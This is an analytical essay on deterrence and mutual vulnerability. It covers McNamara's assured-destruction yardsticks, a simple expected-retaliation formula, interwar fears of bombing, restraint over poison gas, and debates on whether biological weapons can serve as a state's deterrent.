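# Non-nuclear sources of mutual vulnerability between AI-armed states

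## What makes a threat of retaliation assured?

Deterrence means preventing an attack by persuading the would-be attacker that it would end up worse off. Between the nuclear powers, it took an extreme form during the Cold War called mutual assured destruction. Each side could destroy the other's society even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither could expect to survive a nuclear war it started. Advances in artificial intelligence raise the question of whether states could threaten one another with ruin by other means, such as engineered pathogens, mass drone attacks, attacks on automated infrastructure, or sabotage of a rival's industry or AI projects. Nuclear deterrence is the natural benchmark for these threats, partly because American planners in the 1960s specified in numbers what they thought an assured threat required.

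Deterrence by punishment means threatening an attacker with harm that outweighs the gains of an attack, while deterrence by denial means making the attack unlikely to succeed. A submarine full of missiles deters by punishment, and a shield that stopped nearly every incoming missile would deter by denial. The two overlap, since a submarine that no enemy can find also denies that enemy a successful disarming attack.

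An attacker may try to escape punishment by first destroying the means of retaliation. A state has a second-strike capability if its forces can survive such a first strike and still retaliate. Assured destruction also requires the surviving forces to be able to inflict unacceptable damage, meaning a loss that the attacker believes no plausible gain would justify. Mutual vulnerability is a looser condition in which each of two states can badly hurt the other and neither can prevent it, but the harm may fall well short of ruin.

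Owning nuclear weapons does not by itself make retaliation assured. In "The Delicate Balance of Terror", an essay carried in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed the belief that two nuclear arsenals automatically produce a stalemate, and called the requirements for deterrence "stringent".

### McNamara's yardsticks

Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, turned those requirements into official policy. In the *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, McNamara (1967) defined assured destruction as a highly reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor, or combination of aggressors, even after absorbing a surprise first strike. He added that the aggressor had to believe that the capability was real and that the will to use it would not waver.

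To size a missile force, a planner also needs a figure for unacceptable damage. McNamara's memorandum *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, from the U.S. Department of Defense, suggested about a quarter of the Soviet population (55 million people) and more than two-thirds of Soviet industry. The figures later fell. *Assured Destruction* (2011), by the arms control specialist Michael Krepon on Arms Control Wonk, gives the original range as 25 to 30 percent of the population and two-thirds of industry, and the later one as 20 to 25 percent and half of industry. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, in the US State Department's documentary history, gives the same later figures, citing two of McNamara's former officials, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who described the level as a "judgment" by the Secretary that the President and Congress accepted.

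The judgment was based in good part on cost. According to the same note, McNamara's analysts calculated that 100 one-megaton warheads delivered in retaliation would kill about 37 million people, 15 percent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 percent of industrial capacity. With 200 warheads, the shares would rise to 21 and 72 percent. Beyond that, each extra warhead would add less and less damage. The later yardstick is therefore close to the point where adding warheads stops making much difference, which depends on American spending and Soviet geography and is little guide to what Soviet leaders could bear. Domestic politics also played a part. Krepon quotes McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser in those years, as saying that McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find that number large enough, when the Air Force wanted between 2,400 and 10,000.

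Under McNamara, the U.S. Department of Defense conceded in *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965) that it could not, and need not, specify exactly how much destruction would deter. The actual war plan followed a different and harsher standard. A June 1964 Joint Staff review obtained by the National Security Archive (2018) shows that the plan required 95 percent damage to the top-priority nuclear targets. The percentages are best read as a rough marker for the scale of loss that American officials thought would deter anyone.

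### Why nuclear weapons suited the purpose

Planners could calculate the damage in advance. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, points out that cities and large infrastructure do not move, so the target list stays roughly constant and the result depends mainly on the attacker's arsenal. The effects also come at once, and Krepon notes that the yardstick counted only deaths from the immediate effects. By contrast, *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2004) lists delayed effects, sensitivity to weather and the risk of infecting friendly forces among the main drawbacks of biological weapons.

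There was also no adequate defence. According to the 1965 memorandum, it was "virtually impossible" to give the American population anything close to perfect protection, even if the United States struck first. The Soviet Union could cancel out new defences for substantially less than they would cost the United States. It also had three separate means of attack (land-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers), each able to do severe damage alone, so a very good defence against one had limited value. Enthoven and Smith's studies found that American and Soviet deaths would be very high whether the United States defended no cities, 25 or about 52. McNamara came to believe that missile defences harmed stability, because a state that fears losing its ability to retaliate will build more missiles. In June 1967 he explained this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, whom the National Security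 Archive (2021) describes as "bemused" by the lecture.

Launchers could survive an attack if they were hidden. In 1967 the United States had 41 Polaris submarines carrying 656 missile launchers, most of them hidden at sea at any moment. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* shows the value of hiding by estimating the ten-year cost of a thousand pounds of missile payload. Payload on Minuteman II missiles in fixed silos cost $4.5 million in the inventory. Counting only payload that would survive and work, it cost $6.9 million after a light Soviet attack and $62 million after a heavy one. Polaris payload cost more in the inventory, at $14.2 million. Allowing for readiness and reliability raised that to $31.8 million, but even a heavy attack would not raise it further.

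The victim of a large missile attack would also have little doubt about whom to punish, because radar can track the missiles and very few states could mount such an attack.

Finally, a nuclear state could describe its forces publicly without weakening its threat of retaliation. McNamara did so in his 1967 speech, telling the public how many missiles, submarines and bombers the United States had and what they could do. Nothing in the speech would have helped a Soviet general sink a Polaris submarine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966), an internal summary of McNamara's views, says that his strategy depended heavily on telling potential enemies about American capabilities and intentions. The same openness could undermine a threat based on weapons that work only while they stay secret.

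### Where nuclear deterrence fell short

In practice, part of the retaliatory force was always vulnerable during the Cold War. McNamara expected a Soviet first strike to destroy perhaps half of the American bombers on the ground. For years the Soviet side was much worse off. Leitenberg quotes Henry Kissinger's recollection that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the Soviet Union had 60 or 70 truly strategic weapons against about 2,000 American ones. By the 1970s, American analysts were arguing about a "window of vulnerability" for their own land-based missiles. The debate faded without a technical solution when the Scowcroft commission argued in 1983 that one vulnerable part of the force did not matter while other parts could survive.

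Vulnerable forces make false alarms more dangerous. A commander who expects to lose missiles on the ground has a reason to launch them on warning, and warnings can be wrong. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported American missile launches that had not happened, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. McNamara had seen the problem two decades earlier, and wanted to depend less on forces whose survival required a hair-trigger response and more on forces that could ride out an attack under firm political control. That control required command systems that could also survive, so it depended on organisation and communications as much as on weapons.

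Assured retaliation also depended on resolve. Leitenberg describes an argument by Paul Nitze, a veteran American defence official, that the Soviet Union could destroy most American land-based missiles with a small part of its own and keep enough in reserve to destroy American cities. Facing that reserve, an American president might decide not to retaliate, and Soviet leaders who foresaw this could extract concessions without firing. Bundy, the strategist Bernard Brodie, the physicist Richard Garwin and others replied that the attack would fail, and that in any case no Soviet leader could count on American restraint. The second reply seems stronger because it holds even if the missiles were as vulnerable as Nitze feared. An attacker has to be confident that retaliation will not come, and it is hard to see where that confidence could come from. Still, doubt about American resolve influenced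 policy. Drell and von Hippel (1976) describe how James Schlesinger, Secretary of Defense in 1974, argued for limited strikes on military targets, saying they would make an American nuclear threat more believable.

Governments also never fully accepted being vulnerable. Leitenberg reads declassified records as strong evidence that American commanders intended to strike Soviet nuclear forces pre-emptively, and Soviet doctrine also called for pre-emption, at least until the late 1960s. Retaliation may now be getting harder to assure. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal roundtable on emerging technologies, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) warn that AI-enabled surveillance, stealthy autonomous systems and very fast munitions could together put even mobile missiles and submarines at some additional risk. They add that an attacker using non-nuclear weapons against those forces might expect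 its victim to hesitate before responding with nuclear weapons.

### Expected retaliation as a sum

A simple formula helps to compare such different threats. It estimates the loss that an attacker should expect from retaliation:

L = a × s × p × D

Here *a* is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and punishes it, *s* is the share of the retaliatory force that survives the first strike, *p* is the share of the survivors that gets through the defences, and *D* is the damage if the whole force got through. The unit of damage is U, the unacceptable level. If the expected damage *L* is at least 1U, the attacker suffers unacceptable damage on average. If *L* is smaller, the threat may still deter an attack with modest gains, but it is not assured destruction.

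The numbers below are illustrative and describe no real force.

| | Nuclear force | Sabotage force |
|---|---|---|
| a, identification and punishment | 1 | 0.7 |
| s, survival | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| p, penetration | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| D, damage at full strength | 20U | 3U |
| L, expected retaliation | 3.6U | about 0.25U |

The nuclear force loses four-fifths of its weapons in the first strike and still threatens more than three times the unacceptable level of damage. Its survival rate could drop to about one weapon in eighteen before L fell below U. The sabotage force starts with a D of three times U, but its L is only a quarter of U. Perfecting any one stage would still leave L below U. Perfect identification and punishment would raise it to 0.36U, perfect survival to 0.63U, and perfect penetration to 0.84U. A threat that depends on several uncertain stages needs a very large D, which nuclear weapons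 had.

An attacker is deterred by its own estimate of L, which may be far from the truth. McNamara's memorandum shows how widely estimates can differ. He wrote that a very cautious Soviet planner, assessing one possible future missile force, would conclude that it could kill fewer than 10 percent of Americans after an American pre-emptive strike. Elsewhere, he estimated that the Soviet forces he expected in 1971 could kill 28 percent after such a strike. The higher estimate passes the yardstick he applied to his own forces, but the lower one falls well short of it.

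The formula has limits. In open war the attacker's identity is rarely in doubt, so *a* is close to 1 unless the victim might shrink from retaliating; *a* is low mostly for covert attacks. The terms also affect one another. Nitze in effect argued that *a* falls when *s* does, since a victim with few weapons left has more to fear from a second round. Fewer surviving missiles are also easier for a defence to stop, which lowers *p*. McNamara noted that decoys and other aids to penetration take up room on a missile that could otherwise hold explosive payload, so a state may have to accept a lower *D* to raise *p*.

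Straight multiplication also misstates how damage accumulates. In the Systems Analysis figures, halving the number of delivered warheads from 200 to 100 cuts deaths by less than a third, because the first warheads fall on the largest cities. Other weapons could have the opposite pattern, where a society easily absorbs attacks until enough of them arrive together.

The most serious limit is that L is an average. Suppose one force will certainly inflict 1.5U, and another has a one-in-ten chance of inflicting 15U and otherwise does nothing. L is the same for both. A government that expects to lose everything if it waits might risk attacking the second, while a cautious one might fear the second more than the first. Strategists disagree about whether such an uncertain threat can deter, most sharply in the case of biological weapons. Nuclear planners faced the same problem on a smaller scale.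 The 1966–1970 memorandum distinguished uncertainty about whether a system could meet its specification from uncertainty about whether it would work in a nuclear war, which nobody had experienced. It described uncertainty about what the opponent would build and how he would attack as perhaps the most pervasive kind.

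## Did fear of bombing prevent war before nuclear weapons?

Between the two world wars, many Europeans believed that a fleet of bombers could ruin a country within weeks. Governments tried to ban bombers, then built them in the hope of deterring one another, but still went to war in 1939. Quester (1966), in *Deterrence before Hiroshima*, found that writers between 1900 and 1945 already used terms such as "deterrence", "limited war" and "balance of terror". The interwar period is the closest thing to a historical test of whether great powers can deter one another with a non-nuclear threat of ruin.

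### The knock-out blow

German air raids on the County of London in the First World War killed 594 people and injured 1,708, according to figures a minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 1937). These losses were tiny compared with those at the front, but the public's reaction alarmed officials. On one night in February 1918, as many as 300,000 Londoners crowded into Underground stations. In 1924 a government committee concluded that the effect of bombing on morale would far outweigh the physical damage.

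The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued that an independent air force could win a war largely on its own by attacking the enemy's cities. Meilinger (1997), in *The Paths of Heaven*, credits him with seeing the importance of air power early but says that he grossly overestimated what bombing would do to civilians. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force (RAF) through the 1920s, wanted to bomb industry and transport, and expected the shock to break the population's will. Meilinger insists that Trenchard never advocated bombing the population itself, though bombing factories would still have endangered the people living near them.

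The best-known statement of the fear came from Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, who told the House of Commons in a disarmament debate that "the bomber will always get through" (Baldwin, 1932, *A Fear for the Future*). He argued that defenders of a large town would have to search sectors of up to hundreds of cubic miles of air, often full of cloud, and would catch only the occasional aeroplane. He concluded that the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours.

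Baldwin did not think this would keep the peace. He said that fear might deter people from war but was much more likely to make them want more weapons. Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019) describes a later debate in which Baldwin used his phrase to argue for an air force equal to any rival's, while the Labour opposition used it to argue that such forces were futile.

### Counting the dead in advance

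British planners had very little evidence for estimating how many casualties bombing would cause. Richard Titmuss, the official historian of Britain's wartime social services, reconstructed their method in two chapters, *The Expected Attack* and *The Expected Consequences*. In 1924 the Air Staff based its estimate on the sixteen night raids that German aeroplanes had made on London in 1917 and 1918. It divided 1,088 casualties by an estimated 21 tons of bombs and rounded the result to 50 casualties per ton, a third of them deaths.

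Titmuss found several problems with this multiplier. Two raids had caused more than 40 percent of the casualties. British anti-aircraft shells had caused 130, and a rush for a shelter another 28. The casualty rate was also bound to fall during a long bombardment, because people would leave the city. Across the country, the First World War raids had caused only 16 casualties per ton. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the multiplier came from, but they kept using it.

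Meanwhile, the expected tonnage of bombs rose. In 1924 the forecast for London was 100 tons on the first day and less thereafter. In 1937 the Air Staff started from 1,710 German bombers able to carry 2,250 tons a day, assumed that a third of them would attack France, and deducted more for fighters, guns, bad weather and wear. This left 644 tons a day, though the Air Staff thought 3,500 tons possible on the first day.

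The often-repeated forecast of 600,000 dead in two months also dates from 1937. The Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British defence planning, used it as a working assumption to estimate what compensating civilians might cost. It assumed that sixty days of bombing would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million, which is what 600 tons a day would produce at 50 casualties per ton.

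Other officials planned accordingly. The Ministry of Health estimated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, and the Home Office considered burning bodies in lime because it expected too little timber for coffins. Psychiatrists warned that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. The head of the London police asked for about 17,000 troops to help control the crowds leaving the city.

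In a later chapter, *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss compared the forecasts with events.

| | Pre-war forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties per ton of bombs | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities, 1940–41 |
| Bombs on London | close to 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | under 10,000 tons from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Civilians killed in Britain | 600,000 in 60 days | about 60,000 in the whole war |
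| Homes destroyed or beyond repair | at least 500,000 in the first year | 222,000 in the whole war |
| Homes damaged | 1 to 2 million in the first year | about 3.5 million in the whole war |

The Blitz, the German bombing campaign of September 1940 to May 1941, killed a little over 40,000 people. Germany dropped more bombs than the 1937 costing implied, about 57,000 tons on the United Kingdom by the end of 1941 against 36,000, but it took far longer than the expected two months. This gave people time to evacuate, build shelters and make repairs. Each ton of bombs also damaged more houses than planners had expected. By June 1941 the bombing had made some 2.25 million people homeless, at least temporarily. Officials had planned for mass deaths, even stockpiling burial forms, and were unprepared for so many homeless people.

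The expected mass panic never came. Titmuss notes that this does not show how Londoners would have borne the attack planners had imagined, which was several times heavier and would have started on the first day of the war. He also shows that the government had better evidence before the war. The Home Office had raised its estimate to 72 casualties per ton of bombs after a few days of bombing in Barcelona in March 1938. About six months after adopting that figure, it received data for almost the whole Spanish Civil War, which gave 17 per ton. Titmuss could not establish whether anyone acted on the new data.

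### From banning bombers to building them

Governments first responded to the fear by trying to remove its cause. At the World Disarmament Conference in Geneva, which opened in 1932, they discussed abolishing bombers or outlawing the bombing of civilians. Overy (1992) explains why they failed in *Air Power and the Origins of Deterrence Theory before 1939*. An airliner could be turned into a bomber, so a ban would have required control of civil aviation. France would not grant Germany equal treatment. Britain wanted to go on bombing rebels in its empire, which it found a cheap way of keeping order. Few governments trusted the others to comply, especially after Hitler took power in January 1933.

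From 1934, British leaders looked to their own bomber force as a deterrent. RAF planners anticipated much of later nuclear strategy. Politicians ruled out striking first, so the planners prepared for retaliation and argued over whether to target enemy air bases or industry and cities. They mostly chose industry, partly because tests had shown that ground crews could repair a bombed airfield within hours. They picked the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, as a target roughly equivalent to London.

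The force could not carry out the plan. Its bombers could barely reach beyond north-west Germany from British bases, and their crews had little practice in navigation or bombing. According to the Bomber Command Museum of Canada, the head of Bomber Command told the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, shortly before the Munich crisis of 1938 that the force was virtually useless in its present state. Chamberlain also made the threat of retaliation less believable by telling the Commons that deliberate attacks on civilians were against international law.

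German commanders doubted that anyone could win a war by bombing cities. They had built the Luftwaffe, the German air force, mainly to support the army, and their own studies in 1939 found it incapable of a serious strategic campaign against Britain. British intelligence missed this. The RAF assumed that Germany would fight the way the RAF itself wanted to, so it planned against a knock-out blow that the Luftwaffe could not deliver. In the formula for expected retaliation, the British greatly overestimated D, the damage at full strength, while Hitler had a fairly accurate idea of how little damage the British could do to Germany.

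### Munich and the outbreak of war

In September 1938 Hitler threatened to seize the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. At Munich, Chamberlain and the French prime minister, Édouard Daladier, agreed to let him have it. Shortly before the agreement, General Edmund Ironside wrote in his diary that exposing Britain to German air attack would be suicide. William Bullitt, an American ambassador, told President Roosevelt the lesson was that a country with enough aeroplanes would not have to go to Berchtesgaden, Hitler's mountain retreat, where Chamberlain had gone to negotiate.

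The bomber's influence is still open to dispute. Overy accepts that it affected both prime ministers, but points out that on 28 September, the day before the conference, both countries would have fought if Germany had taken Czech territory by force. On that reading, fear of bombing made them readier to concede the Sudetenland, but they were still willing to fight. Britain also had a small army and a public that dreaded another war, so the effect of the air threat is hard to isolate. The effect is clearer in March 1939, when Germany used the threat of bombing to help force the submission of what remained of Czechoslovakia, which had no comparable threat to make in return.

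A year after Munich, fear of bombing failed to prevent war between the great powers. In March 1939 the Air Ministry raised its estimate of the likely attack to 700 tons a day for the first fortnight. Britain nevertheless guaranteed Poland's independence later that month and declared war on Germany in September. Britain's own threats also failed to stop Hitler. Alexandroff and Rosecrance's *Deterrence in 1939* treats this as a real failure of deterrence, since Britain did try to deter him. But Britain could threaten Germany only with defeat in the long term, and Germany's short-term prospects looked too good for that to matter. The ability to deliver a knock-out blow from the air would have let Britain threaten immediate punishment.

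### How radar and fighters changed the calculation

Baldwin's 1932 argument depended on the difficulty of finding bombers in a large volume of sky. In February 1935 British scientists showed that they could detect an aircraft by the radio waves it reflected, the method that became radar. In March 1936 a member of Parliament asked Baldwin, by then prime minister, whether he still believed that there was no effective defence. Hansard's *Air Defence* records his reply that "valuable progress" had been made but that it would not be in the public interest to say how. By 1939 a chain of coastal radar stations could report approaching formations, and controllers on the ground could direct fighters to meet them, so the fighters no longer had to patrol and hope for an encounter.

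From 1937 the government shifted its emphasis from bombers to fighters, against the RAF's wishes. Thomas Inskip, the minister coordinating defence, said the air force's job was to stop the Germans from knocking Britain out, not to deliver an early knock-out blow of its own. In February 1939 Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, predicted that heavy losses would halt a German bombing campaign within a month.

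Dowding's prediction could hold even if most of the bombers got through on any given day. Suppose that an air force attacks daily, loses 10 percent of its aircraft each time, and cannot replace them. After ten days it has about 35 percent of its original strength, and after twenty days about 12 percent. Over sixty days it can fly only as many sorties as the full force could have flown in ten, so it delivers only a sixth of the planned weight of bombs. Conventional bombers had to return many times to do ruinous damage, which gave the defenders many chances to shoot them down, whereas a nuclear-armed bomber needs to get through only once.

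In the summer of 1940, British fighters inflicted heavier losses by day than the Luftwaffe could sustain, so it turned increasingly to bombing at night, when fighters seldom found the bombers. Baldwin's claim that the bomber would always get through remained largely true at night for some time. But switching to night raids reduced the harm, because day raids caused roughly 50 percent more casualties per ton of bombs.

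### How restraint over cities broke down

Neither Britain nor Germany began the war by bombing the other's cities. Quester's 1963 article *Bargaining and Bombing During World War II in Europe* notes that restraints on bombing lasted "an unexpectedly long time". Mutual deterrence explains this only in part, according to Sallagar's account in *The Road to Total War* (1969), a RAND study. Hitler hoped that Britain would agree to a settlement, and he wanted to save terror bombing for an enemy that was already beaten. He also lacked suitable bases until the summer of 1940. Sallagar does not list fear of British retaliation among the main reasons for German restraint. The British believed they had more to fear than the Germans did, and they also had moral objections to killing civilians.

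British restraint eroded gradually. On 14 May 1940, German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, killing more than 800 civilians (Land, *A Necessary Evil*, 2018). With the battle in France also going badly, the Cabinet dropped the rule that Bomber Command could attack only purely military objectives in the narrowest sense, and asked instead for targets as closely related as possible to military establishments. Sallagar thinks ministers did not grasp the gravity of this step and believed they could stop the escalation whenever they liked. But crews flying at night could rarely hit a precise target, so they bombed the towns around it. When the Cabinet made undermining German civilian morale the main aim of the bombing in 1942, it was largely approving what crews were already doing.

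In late August 1940 German aircraft bombed London by accident, and Britain replied with raids on Berlin. On 7 September the Luftwaffe began its main assault on London, which Hitler presented as a reprisal. Sallagar calls the Berlin raids a "spurious excuse". He thinks Hitler would have attacked London anyway, because he needed a way out of an invasion he had repeatedly postponed and did not dare to attempt. The British had assumed that reprisals would be proportionate, but Hitler did not share that assumption.

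Sallagar also observes that the image of the knock-out blow did not deter British leaders from steps that could provoke it, perhaps because the image had faded during a year of waiting. Overy judges that, over the whole period, the theory was ahead of the technology. This is consistent with Quester, since people can reason carefully about deterrence and still misjudge the weapon. While nobody had tried the knock-out blow, fear of it could push governments towards disarmament talks, rearmament and perhaps concessions at Munich. But it could not prevent war once Hitler discounted the threat and the British decided they could survive it.

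### Why nobody used gas

Restraint over poison gas held during the Second World War, when the main powers in Europe fought for almost six years without using it on any significant scale against one another's armies or cities. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of gas in war, but Baldwin told the Commons in 1932 that war would break down all such conventions. British planners took the threat seriously, and Britain had manufactured 19.5 million gas-mask containers by the end of 1937.

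Overy sees gas as the one case before 1945 in which mutual deterrence plainly worked. Both sides had large stocks, expected the other to have them too, and believed that the other could and would retaliate. Churchill publicly warned in May 1942 that Britain would use gas against Germany if Germany used it on the Soviet front, and Roosevelt publicly promised retaliation in kind in June 1943. Germany had a substantial lead, including new nerve agents that its enemies lacked, but German intelligence assumed that the Western powers were ahead, and this mistake helped deter Hitler.

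Deterrence is only one possible explanation for the restraint in using gas, and the evidence does not clearly distinguish it from the others. Gas had limited military value against troops with masks, and an army that used it might have to advance through contaminated ground. Armies also had to train and supply their own men for gas warfare, and commanders with other priorities had little wish to start it. Some historians point to Hitler's own gassing in 1918, but personal aversion is a weak explanation for restraint by a regime that murdered people in gas chambers. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, both against opponents who could not reply in kind. That fits deterrence well, but those opponents also had few masks, so gas was more useful against them.

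Fear of retaliation probably helped prevent the use of gas, though it did not have to be enough on its own. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to study using gas against Germany, and they advised against it. States are easier to deter from using a weapon when it offers only modest gains, and bombing offered Britain much more in 1940, when it had few other ways of hitting Germany.

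The line between using gas and not using it was also much clearer than the line between bombing a railway yard and bombing the town around it. A bomber crew that missed its target at night could hit the town without anyone having decided to bomb it. Using gas required somebody to order it, so Hitler's mistaken belief in Allied superiority could go untested until the end of the war.

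## Have biological weapons ever worked as a state's deterrent?

Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm people, livestock or crops. They are known as the "poor man's atomic bomb" because a state that cannot afford nuclear weapons might hope to deter its enemies with them instead. In the early 2000s, the political scientists Susan Martin and Gregory Koblentz took opposite views on whether this could work, largely because they disagreed about how reliable retaliation must be to deter an enemy.

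### Is a small chance of catastrophe enough?

Martin argued in 2002 that biological weapons are a poor choice for the battlefield but a plausible strategic deterrent. She accepted that their effects are less certain than those of nuclear weapons, but thought the possible loss was so large that even a small probability of a successful reprisal should deter an attack on a state's vital interests. According to Koblentz's summary, she forecast that small states could use the weapons to deter major powers from intervening against them. She expected this "biological revolution" to reach more countries than the nuclear revolution had, because biological weapons are easier to acquire.

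Koblentz accepted that a biological attack could, under the right conditions, kill as many people as a nuclear bomb. He cited an estimate by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that an anthrax attack could cause up to 3 million casualties. But he denied that a state could count on inflicting such losses in retaliation, for two reasons.

One obstacle to deterrence with biological weapons is uncertainty about their effects. Planners could calculate nuclear damage in advance, but nobody can realistically rehearse a biological attack without experimenting on people. A state that strikes first can wait for favourable conditions, but a state that is retaliating may not be able to. *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era* (Pilch and Pomper, 2020) describes Japan as the only country to use biological weapons extensively during the Second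 World War. Japan's attacks and experiments in China killed very large numbers of people, yet its programme never produced a reliably effective weapon. In 1941 one attack apparently infected Japan's own troops, causing nearly 10,000 cases of cholera and 1,700 deaths.

Koblentz's other reason is that defences exist. Vaccines, drugs, masks and quarantine can reduce the harm, and an enemy can doubt that its reprisal would work even if the government it is targeting does not keep them at full readiness. In December 2002, with war against Iraq approaching, the United States announced a plan to vaccinate nearly a million soldiers, health officials and medical workers against smallpox. By late 2003 it had vaccinated more than 500,000 military personnel but fewer than 40,000 civilians, against a civilian goal of 440,000. This supports Koblentz's argument for armies, but less so for cities, which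 would be the natural target of a reprisal.

The formula for expected retaliation helps show where the two disagree. The numbers below, again illustrative, describe a biological force that could do ten times the unacceptable level of damage if all of it survived and worked against an unprotected population.

| | Attacker has not prepared | Attacker prepares its population first | Attacker does not know the force exists |
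|---|---|---|---|
| a, identification and punishment | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| s, survival | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| p, penetration | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| D, damage at full strength | 10U | 10U | 0 in the attacker's estimate |
| L, as the attacker estimates it | 1.35U | about 0.23U | 0 |

Martin's argument holds in the first column, where the average is still above U even though less than a seventh of the potential damage gets through. The second column reflects Koblentz's point that aggressors can prepare for a reprisal because they know when the war will start. Nuclear planners had much less reason to worry about such preparations.

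The 1.35U in the first column is only an average, and a desperate government might gamble on the reprisal failing. Martin is therefore persuasive that biological weapons could sometimes deter, and Koblentz that they could not provide assured destruction. Koblentz accepts that they might deter biological attacks or add to a state's general ability to deter. The two do contradict each other on whether the spread of these weapons would be stabilising, which Martin expects and Koblentz does not.

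### Iraq and North Korea kept their threats secret

The third column of the table closely resembles Iraq's position during the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq held back a secret reserve of mobile missiles with chemical and biological warheads. Its leaders authorised missile commanders in advance to launch them if a nuclear weapon struck Baghdad, or if the commanders lost contact with the leadership there. In principle this was a second-strike force, because mobile missiles are hard to find and the standing orders meant that killing the leadership would not prevent a reprisal.

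However, according to Koblentz, Israel and the United States did not know about these arrangements until Iraqi officials revealed them in 1995. The reserve therefore cannot explain why nobody used a nuclear weapon against Baghdad. The second launch condition was also dangerous, because ordinary bombing could have cut the commanders' links with the capital, and the coalition had no way of knowing that this might set off a biological attack.

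It is unclear whether Iraq intended its biological weapons mainly as a deterrent. Iraq said in 1995 that it did, but United Nations inspectors found evidence that it had also planned to use its chemical and biological weapons in surprise attacks. Koblentz warns that governments have an incentive to present such programmes as defensive.

North Korea may have made a more serious mistake in the late 1960s. Its leaders reportedly behaved aggressively because they believed their new chemical and biological weapons would deter a strong American response. The United States did not know about the weapons, so they could not deter it, and it reacted forcefully. The North Korean leadership then moderated its behaviour and reconsidered the weapons' value as a deterrent. Koblentz takes this story from a single account by the analyst Joseph Bermudez, and it is hard to check what North Korean leaders believed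 at the time.

Neither case quite refutes Martin. She could reply that these states failed because they hid their weapons, and that an announced arsenal might have done better. But hiding them made some sense, because a biological attack works best against people who do not expect it, and a government that describes its weapons in detail also tells its enemies which defences to prepare.

### The superpowers made opposite choices

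The United States had a biological arsenal for more than two decades. During the Second World War it reserved the right to reply in kind to a biological attack, and by 1969 it had a stockpile of nearly 80 tons. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced the weapons without asking for anything in return. He extended the ban to toxins less than three months later.

Nixon said that no previous president had ordered a thorough review of the subject. He recalled that officials had treated the country's biological capabilities as "taboo" during his eight years on the National Security Council under Eisenhower. In public, the government justified the decision to renounce biological weapons largely by calling their effects unpredictable and uncontrollable and their military value doubtful. Koblentz gives two further reasons. American nuclear and conventional forces could already inflict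 mass casualties and deter a biological attack, so biological weapons added little. Officials also did not want to encourage other countries to build weapons they had concluded were destructive and relatively easy to obtain.

The American decision is weak evidence against Martin, because her argument matters most for states without a large nuclear arsenal. The fear of proliferation gives her some support, since it rested on the assumption that a weak country with biological weapons could threaten a strong one. Koblentz also cautions against generalising from the American case. The number of countries suspected of developing biological weapons rose from four in 1972 to thirteen by the early 2000s, although the strategist Thomas Schelling called them "ridiculous weapons" that nobody wanted.

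In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then greatly expanded its programme. Pilch and Pomper explain that Soviet officials saw the treaty and the arrival of genetic engineering together as a chance to pull ahead of countries that complied. Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that passed for civilian. The Soviet authorities classified the biological programme even more strictly than the nuclear one. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military institute in Sverdlovsk and caused a large outbreak among civilians.

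Deterrence is an unlikely explanation for all this effort. The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons, and it was trying to hide its biological weapons from its rivals. Several former insiders have said that the programme may have been aimed at China, especially in the late 1960s, when the two countries fought on their border and Soviet officials worried about China's much larger population. Koblentz quotes the scholar John Steinbruner, who thought Soviet planners might have hoped to weaken the cities of Western Europe enough for an army to occupy them. Both explanations are guesses about a very secretive general staff, but they suggest that the weapons were meant for fighting a war.

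The secrecy also weakened the Soviet leadership's control over the programme. In May 1990, under American and British pressure, Mikhail Gorbachev secretly ordered Biopreparat to stop researching, developing and testing weapons. The head of Biopreparat, General Yury Kalinin, wrote a loophole into the decree that preserved its funding, then withheld the decree from his institute directors. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador at the time, thought that the top leaders probably did not know everything that was going on. Leaders who cannot find out what weapons they have will find it hard to manage a threat to retaliate with them.

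### What the Biological Weapons Convention bans

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of biological weapons and gas, but not their possession. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to outlaw an entire class of weapons. Under Article I, members promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The article also covers weapons and delivery equipment. Article II requires members to destroy such items or divert them to peaceful purposes. The U.S. State Department (2025) counted 186 member states at the end of 2024. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) gives a more recent figure of 189.

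Whether a member is breaking the convention often depends on the purpose of its work. The convention does not ban research, and it allows members to produce dangerous organisms for protective and other peaceful purposes, such as developing vaccines. It does not define terms such as "protective" and "peaceful". A weapons programme needs much the same people, equipment and laboratories as a defensive programme or a civilian business, and it may not need the large factories and stockpiles that would give inspectors unmistakable evidence.

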